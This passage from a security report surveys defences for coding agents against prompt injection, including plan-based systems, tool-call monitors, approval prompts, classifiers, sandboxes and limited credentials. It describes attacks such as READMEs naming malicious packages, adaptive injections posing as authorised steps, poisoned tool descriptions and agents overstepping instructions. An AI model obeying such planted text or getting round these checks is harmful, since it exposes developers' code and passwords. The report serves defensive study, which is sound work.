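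Restricting the format of the answer doesn't help, since a malicious package can have a short and perfectly valid name. Wang and colleagues call this kind of attack parameter manipulation: the agent uses the right tool with the attacker's argument. The defences they tested could block calls to the wrong tool but did little against a wrong argument. (They did not test CaMeL or FIDES.)

Labels can stop the installation if the policy checks whether the tool call's arguments are trusted. Costa and colleagues use an informal rule in their examples that allows a tool call when the model's decision to make it depended only on trusted input, even if an argument is untrusted. That rule suits a Slack message whose text comes from an email, but it would let the README determine which package is installed. A stricter policy in the same paper also requires trusted arguments. It would block the attack,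 but it would also block installing a package named in a legitimate README.

Before an agent installs a package named in a README, someone has to endorse the name. This is fairly safe if the name must be on a short list that a trusted person has drawn up. An attacker who can only choose among eight approved packages controls three bits of information. Allowing any package in the public registry isn't safe, because an attacker can publish one there.

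A fixed plan can also give untrusted text complete control over an agent's actions. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with the policies off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The program never changed, but the file's contents determined what it did, and injections succeeded in two runs.

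Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for a coding agent. Asking the developer to approve each sensitive action is slow, and the agent could avoid approval by adding an import of a malicious package that the developer later installs. Limiting the agent to trusted documentation and code is safer but makes it much less useful. In the safest design, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent then loses the explanations and examples, which programmers often need most.

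### Harder tasks and the dispute over usefulness

Li, Wen and colleagues argued in *AgentDyn* (February 2026) that AgentDojo makes defences that rely on a plan look more effective than they are. By their count, only six of the benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. The outside text in the benchmark's tasks also rarely contains helpful instructions, whereas a real web page may instruct the agent to log in before paying.

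AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and the management of GitHub repositories, and 560 combinations of task and attack. An average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and every task includes a helpful instruction from a third party. The results with GPT-4o were poor for systems that plan ahead:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
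|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter: chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT: plans at the start, then checks any departures | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign: a model trained to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Progent, which checks each call against a policy, completed only 6.7% of the tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL completed none with any model, which Li and colleagues attribute to its static program. Its perfect security score is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that can't complete the user's tasks is unlikely to complete an attacker's.

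The zero may also be partly due to the test setup. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later study that used the same tasks, left CaMeL out because it needs extensive policies written for each environment. It also classed 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user. A fixed plan should work for at least a few of those, unless they all involve a surprise such as a login page. In addition, CaMeL usually asks the user to approve actions that depend on untrusted data, but Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation.

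They suggest that training a model to resist injections may be more practical than restricting what it can do. Meta SecAlign did keep more of its usefulness, but its 9.0% figure comes from a standard attack template that they describe as weak against the newest models. Meta SecAlign also failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

Estimates of what the restrictions cost vary widely. In July 2026 Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policies cut the share of tasks completed by nearly half. They also cite results for TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, on the Slack tasks:

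| System and tasks | Less restricted | With the defence's checks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo | 84% (undefended agent) | 77% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 66.7% (policies off) | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack | 71% (policies off) | 38% |
| CaMeL with GPT-4o, AgentDyn | 53.3% (undefended agent) | 0% |

The kind of task probably explains much of this variation, although the models and comparisons differ too. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. It does so in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. In AgentDyn, every task requires the agent to revise its plan.

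CaMeL's policies added little measurable security on the banking tasks despite that loss. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, while with them off, one succeeded in 240 completed runs with GPT-5.2 and four in 382 with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. But the benchmark's fixed attacks weren't designed to exploit the arguments of a known plan, so turning the policies off might help a determined attacker more than it did in these tests.

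Garby and colleagues think an agent can avoid most of the trade-off between security and usefulness. Randori, the agent they built in the LLMbda calculus, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. It can do this because its planner is allowed to endorse particular data before reading any of it. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The completion rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points because there were only 16 different tasks. Randori may therefore be no more useful than CaMeL with its policies off, but it seems clearly better than CaMeL with them on.

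In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking the endorsement stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from completing the legitimate task. One of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case. The README case has the same structure, except that the agent installs something instead of making a payment. Allowing endorsements would therefore make a coding agent more useful, but would also expose it to this attack again.

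There is still little evidence from programming tasks. AgentDyn's GitHub tasks come closest, but they involve managing repositories. Wang and colleagues examined the designs of 41 defences and judged that 34 can't support tasks in which the user tells the agent to act on what it reads, such as following a README. Debugging is an extreme case because each step depends on the last error message. A planner can decide in advance to run the tests, but it can't write the fix until the tests show what failed.

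Narrower programming jobs fit these designs much better. In the Cline project's issue sorter, a quarantined model could have read each title and returned one label from a fixed list, and ordinary software could have applied that label. A malicious title could still have caused a wrong label, but it couldn't have run shell commands.

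## What can be enforced when a tool is called or code is run?

Most programming work doesn't fit a plan made in advance, so a coding agent usually chooses its tool calls after reading text that an attacker may have written. A defender can still restrict which calls the framework carries out and what privileges the resulting code runs with.

### Narrow tools

The cheapest restriction is in the design of the tool. Suppose a coding agent needs to run a project's tests. Its developer could offer either of these:

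```
run(command: text)
run_tests(suite: "unit" or "integration", file: path inside the project)
```

`run` accepts anything a shell understands. With `run_tests`, the model can only pick a suite and name a file, and the framework rejects everything else before it starts a process. An attacker who controls the arguments can then do little more than run the wrong tests. (Tests are code too, so this helps only if the attacker can't also write the test files.)

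A file path can't be reduced to a short list of options, so the framework has to ensure that it is treated only as data. It can start the test program without a shell, as recommended for mcp-markdownify-server, and check the full path, as Semantic Kernel's download helper now does. Microsoft's rule is to treat every argument the model can influence as hostile, so the tool should enforce these checks rather than rely on a prompt asking the model to pass only safe paths.

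Offering fewer tools helps as well. Cline's issue sorter, for instance, needed only a function for applying labels.

But `run_tests` is useful only for jobs its developer foresaw, and people choose coding agents largely because they can also do unforeseen ones. If the agent must have a general tool, something has to decide whether to allow each call to it.

### A check on every call

A reference monitor is a component that checks actions against a policy before they take effect. Narisetty and colleagues take its three requirements from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every access, the programs it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

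Several flaws in agent frameworks violate one of these requirements. AutoGen Studio's login check skipped the MCP addresses, so it didn't check every access. An agent that can edit its own permission settings can alter its monitor. Semantic Kernel's original validator had to judge almost all of Python, which is more than anyone can verify.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a monitor for tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. Once the agent has found the account name, the policy is roughly this:

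```
allow search_emails   when sender is Alice and subject is "TODOs for the week"
allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = "alice"
```

Ordinary software checks each call against the rules, applying any "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and blocks a call that matches none. In the example, one of the recent emails contains an injection that gets the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

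Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It also proposes changes as the agent learns more, which is risky because the model then reads tool results that may contain an injection. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If `A(P)` is the set of calls that policy `P` allows, then:

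```
A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)     apply the new policy automatically
otherwise               ask for approval
```

Someone has to approve any policy update that expands the agent's permissions, so an injection that manipulates the policy-writing model can't expand them silently. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful. On ASB, another benchmark, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to simulate a careless user, so the results mainly show how well GPT-4o writes policies and don't test the solver's guarantee. A policy written once from the user's request and never updated already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to zero.

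AgentDojo suits this approach because most of its requests state the whole task. Progent blocked most of the legitimate work on AgentDyn, where most requests leave out part of the task.

Shi and colleagues also state that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires. If the user wants the agent to install whatever package a README names, a rule that allows this also allows the attacker's package. A rule for a general shell tool has to match patterns in free text, the approach that failed in MS-Agent's filter. Per-call rules therefore work much better with narrow tools.

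The easiest way to add Progent to an existing agent is as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. However, the proxy does not intercept calls to the agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent often include the shell. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

### An attacker who knows about the rules

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack designed for it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the policy writer. Their injection described the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the policy writer would allow it. They ran everything three times and averaged the attack success rates:

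| AgentDojo environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The 2.6% is not good evidence that knowing the defence makes an attacker weaker, because it may partly reflect a poor attack. The researchers suspect that the wording aimed at the policy writer was less persuasive to the agent itself. The workspace results don't help settle the question, because the small model ignored those injections even without a defence. In these tests, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

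Progent's developers had reported similar success rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools on this kind of defence. They used only one hand-written template, a much less demanding test than the automated searches Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 other defences. Their test also doesn't show how Progent would do with a stronger agent, or against an attacker who tries to cause harm using only permitted calls. That last case matters most for remote code execution, since a coding agent's permitted calls include running code.

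### Tracking where an argument came from

Progent checks the value of an argument but not its origin, so it can't distinguish a package name that came from the user from one that came from a README. CaMeL and FIDES track origins by building the whole agent around labels. Two systems from 2026 make a similar check just before a tool call.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) treats each argument of a tool call separately. Suppose the log from an automated build gives the path of a file that failed to compile. The agent needs that path to open the file, so trusted code checks that the path is valid and releases it for use only in the `file_path` argument. The log's contents still can't determine which tool is called, mark a change as approved or cause the agent to retry an action. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but the quoted text counts as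 untrusted again if another agent later reads it.

For shell commands, trusted code builds the argument list and never runs a raw command string from outside text. For source code changes, the system authorises the exact change to the files and refuses to apply it if anything differs at that point. Each permission can be used only once, so an injection can't trigger an approved action again.

Checking the format of a tool call doesn't stop untrusted text from determining its arguments, because a call such as `install("some-package")` is well formed no matter who chose the package name. In 192 test cases, requiring well-formed calls stopped the agent from choosing malicious tools, but untrusted text still determined protected arguments every time.

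Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions in 400 coding tasks, of which 231 (58%) were completed safely. Of the rest, the software couldn't parse the model's output in 73, the change wasn't authorised in 61, and the agent acted but didn't accomplish the task in 35. An action counted as unauthorised only if the policy didn't authorise it, so if a validator had wrongly approved an attacker's package, installing it would not have counted as a failure. The study explicitly excludes the quality of validators from its claim.

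That is a large exclusion, because writing the policy is difficult. The policies covered 24 kinds of operation with 149 arguments in total, and needed 141 validator tests. The first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious, even though the system's designer had overseen the policies.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) first explains why reviewing a tool before installing it isn't enough. Two email tools could have identical code, but one has a description that tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other has a description that gets the model to include a password. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a review produces the same evidence for a safe tool and a leaking one, it can never justify removing the check at the moment of use.

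PACE makes two checks when a tool is called or code is run. The first tracks data through the session to see whether anything untrusted or secret could reach a dangerous effect. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises, and the model's output cannot expand that authorisation.

PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and three models. But attacks still succeeded 30.8% of the time on one benchmark with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In a small adaptive search on 30 AgentDojo cases, attacks succeeded in 21 without a defence and in none with PACE, although with so few cases the true rate with PACE could be as high as about 11%.

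The tested version is looser than the one the proofs cover, because it can let through a call that the data-tracking check has blocked if the authority check accepts it. An experiment that tested the parts separately shows why this exception was made. With data tracking alone, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6%, and on a sample of AgentDyn tasks it fell to zero. Even the looser version halved completion on that sample, from 66.7% to 33.3%, though it lost less than three percentage points on the full AgentDyn benchmark.

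Li and colleagues also reran Progent, with much worse results than its developers had reported. On MCPTox, which tests malicious tool descriptions, 8.8% to 46.4% of attacks got past Progent, depending on the model. On the PASB benchmark, the most effective group of attacks succeeded at least 62.5% of the time with every model. A rival team may not have configured Progent as well as its developers would. But the MCPTox result could plausibly be explained by Progent's policy writer, which treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a malicious description can influence the rules from the start.

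### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask the user before taking a risky action. The user can know what they wanted the agent to do, which no policy contains. But a coding agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, often about commands that look alike.

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These high rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

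A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work on a coding task, and partway through replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own computers or code, and some might have been more careful if they had been. Still, the drop in refusals over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

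Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic responded by replacing most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each risky action. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so instructions on a stranger's web page can't reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little.

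The classifier is still a trained model, so it can't provide the guarantee that a small, verifiable monitor can. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic found that in the missed cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the classifier against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against current Claude models with the classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test shows almost nothing about how much the classifier adds. The comparison with OpenAI's Codex is more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer.

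Researchers have repeatedly bypassed both the approval prompts and the command filters in coding agents, so neither should be the only safeguard against untrusted text that tries to steal a developer's passwords.

### Sandboxes

A command filter has to predict what a command will do from its text. A sandbox restricts the running process, so it doesn't matter how an attacker worded the command or whether a harmless-looking script starts something else. The main types differ in what they separate from the rest of the machine:

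| Type | How it works |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system refuses a process access to certain files and networks |
| Container | The process gets its own file system and network, but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system |
| Virtual machine | The process runs on a separate kernel, as if on another computer |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation but the most work to set up, unless the provider hosts it. Code could escape from a container through a flaw in the shared kernel, but code in a virtual machine would also have to get through the software that simulates the computer.

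Coding agents differ in whether their sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine runs in an operating-system sandbox that typically limits it to the current project, with network access off. In Claude Code, the equivalent sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's sandbox, once on, lets shell commands write only to the project, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Shell commands can't contact any internet domain until the user, a setting or the classifier allows it. But they can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks those files. The sandbox applies only to shell commands, so Claude's file-editing tools, local MCP servers and plugins' helper programs run outside it. Anthropic advises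 putting the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program before leaving it to work unattended without permission prompts.

If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Similar behavior in CrewAI was assigned a CVE number. One setting makes Claude Code exit instead, and another stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should turn on both.

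Claude Code's sandbox shows why a monitor must be tamper-proof. Sandboxed commands can't write to the files from which Claude Code loads its permissions and plugins, even when those files are inside the project. Otherwise, an attacker's code could change these files to give itself more access in the next session.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

Code in a sandbox can still read, change or delete anything the sandbox contains. For a coding agent, that includes the project, which the agent needs to edit. An attacker's code could do no more than insert a few lines into the source, and the harm would come later, when the developer ran the program normally or published it. Semantic Kernel's download helper allowed the same kind of delayed attack.

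The attacker's code can also send data to any destination it is allowed to contact. Cutting off the network prevents this, but also prevents the agent from installing packages or reading documentation online. The usual compromise is a list of approved domains. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's setup for its own staff, in which Codex can reach expected destinations, can't reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

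The risk of approving a domain depends on who can upload to it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to take data out, because anyone can have an account there. Its proxy also filters connections by the requested site's name and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it may not stop every connection to an unapproved site.

With the network off, the setup script in 0DIN's demonstration couldn't have fetched the attackers' command. A malicious package named in a README is harder to stop, because it comes from the same public registry as legitimate packages. The sandbox would let the package's code run, and the damage would depend on what data the code could read and where it could send that data.

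File and network restrictions also depend on each other. Code that can read a private key and use the network can send the key away. Code that can write anywhere on the machine can plant a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials available in its environment. The best protection is to keep credentials out of the environment, but an agent that updates a repository has to prove to the server that it has permission.

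One solution is to keep the real credential outside the sandbox. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real value when a command contacts an approved site. An attacker who copies the placeholder doesn't get the credential. But the user has to list each credential to protect, because Anthropic provides no built-in list.

Another option is to give the agent a credential with fewer permissions. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token and gives the agent a credential limited to the repository access it needs. In a pipeline, an issue sorter could have a token that only lets it change labels, and the job that publishes releases could keep its credentials where the sorter can't reach them.

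Credentials can also expire, so someone who finds a one-hour token in a log the next day can't use it. Expiry does little against an automated attack that uses the token within seconds, and neither expiry nor a placeholder stops an attacker from misusing the credential while the session is running. If the agent is allowed to push code to a repository, an attacker who controls the agent can push code too. The proxy adds the real password to the attacker's request just as it would to the user's, which makes the proxy another confused deputy.

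### Meta's Rule of Two

Since every one of these controls leaves something exposed, developers need a way to decide which combinations of access are acceptable. Meta proposed one in *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
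- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practices, such as giving each program as few privileges as possible.

Simon Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as stolen data. His earlier warning about the "lethal trifecta" concerned agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without private data to steal.

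Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can act freely, but only on things that don't matter to the user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer has to work out whether anything the agent can change is sensitive instead of just counting its features.

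A typical coding agent has all three properties, because it reads text from strangers, works on a machine that holds source code and passwords, and runs commands. Without A, it couldn't read outside documentation or bug reports, and without C, it couldn't run commands or make edits. The remaining option is to restrict B, which sandboxes and limited credentials help to do. An agent that works on a public project in a disposable virtual machine, with no passwords, comes close to satisfying the rule, provided someone reviews its changes before using them. Private source code is itself sensitive, so an agent working on it needs supervision under the rule. Anthropic's experiment suggests that repeated approval prompts are a poor way to provide that supervision.
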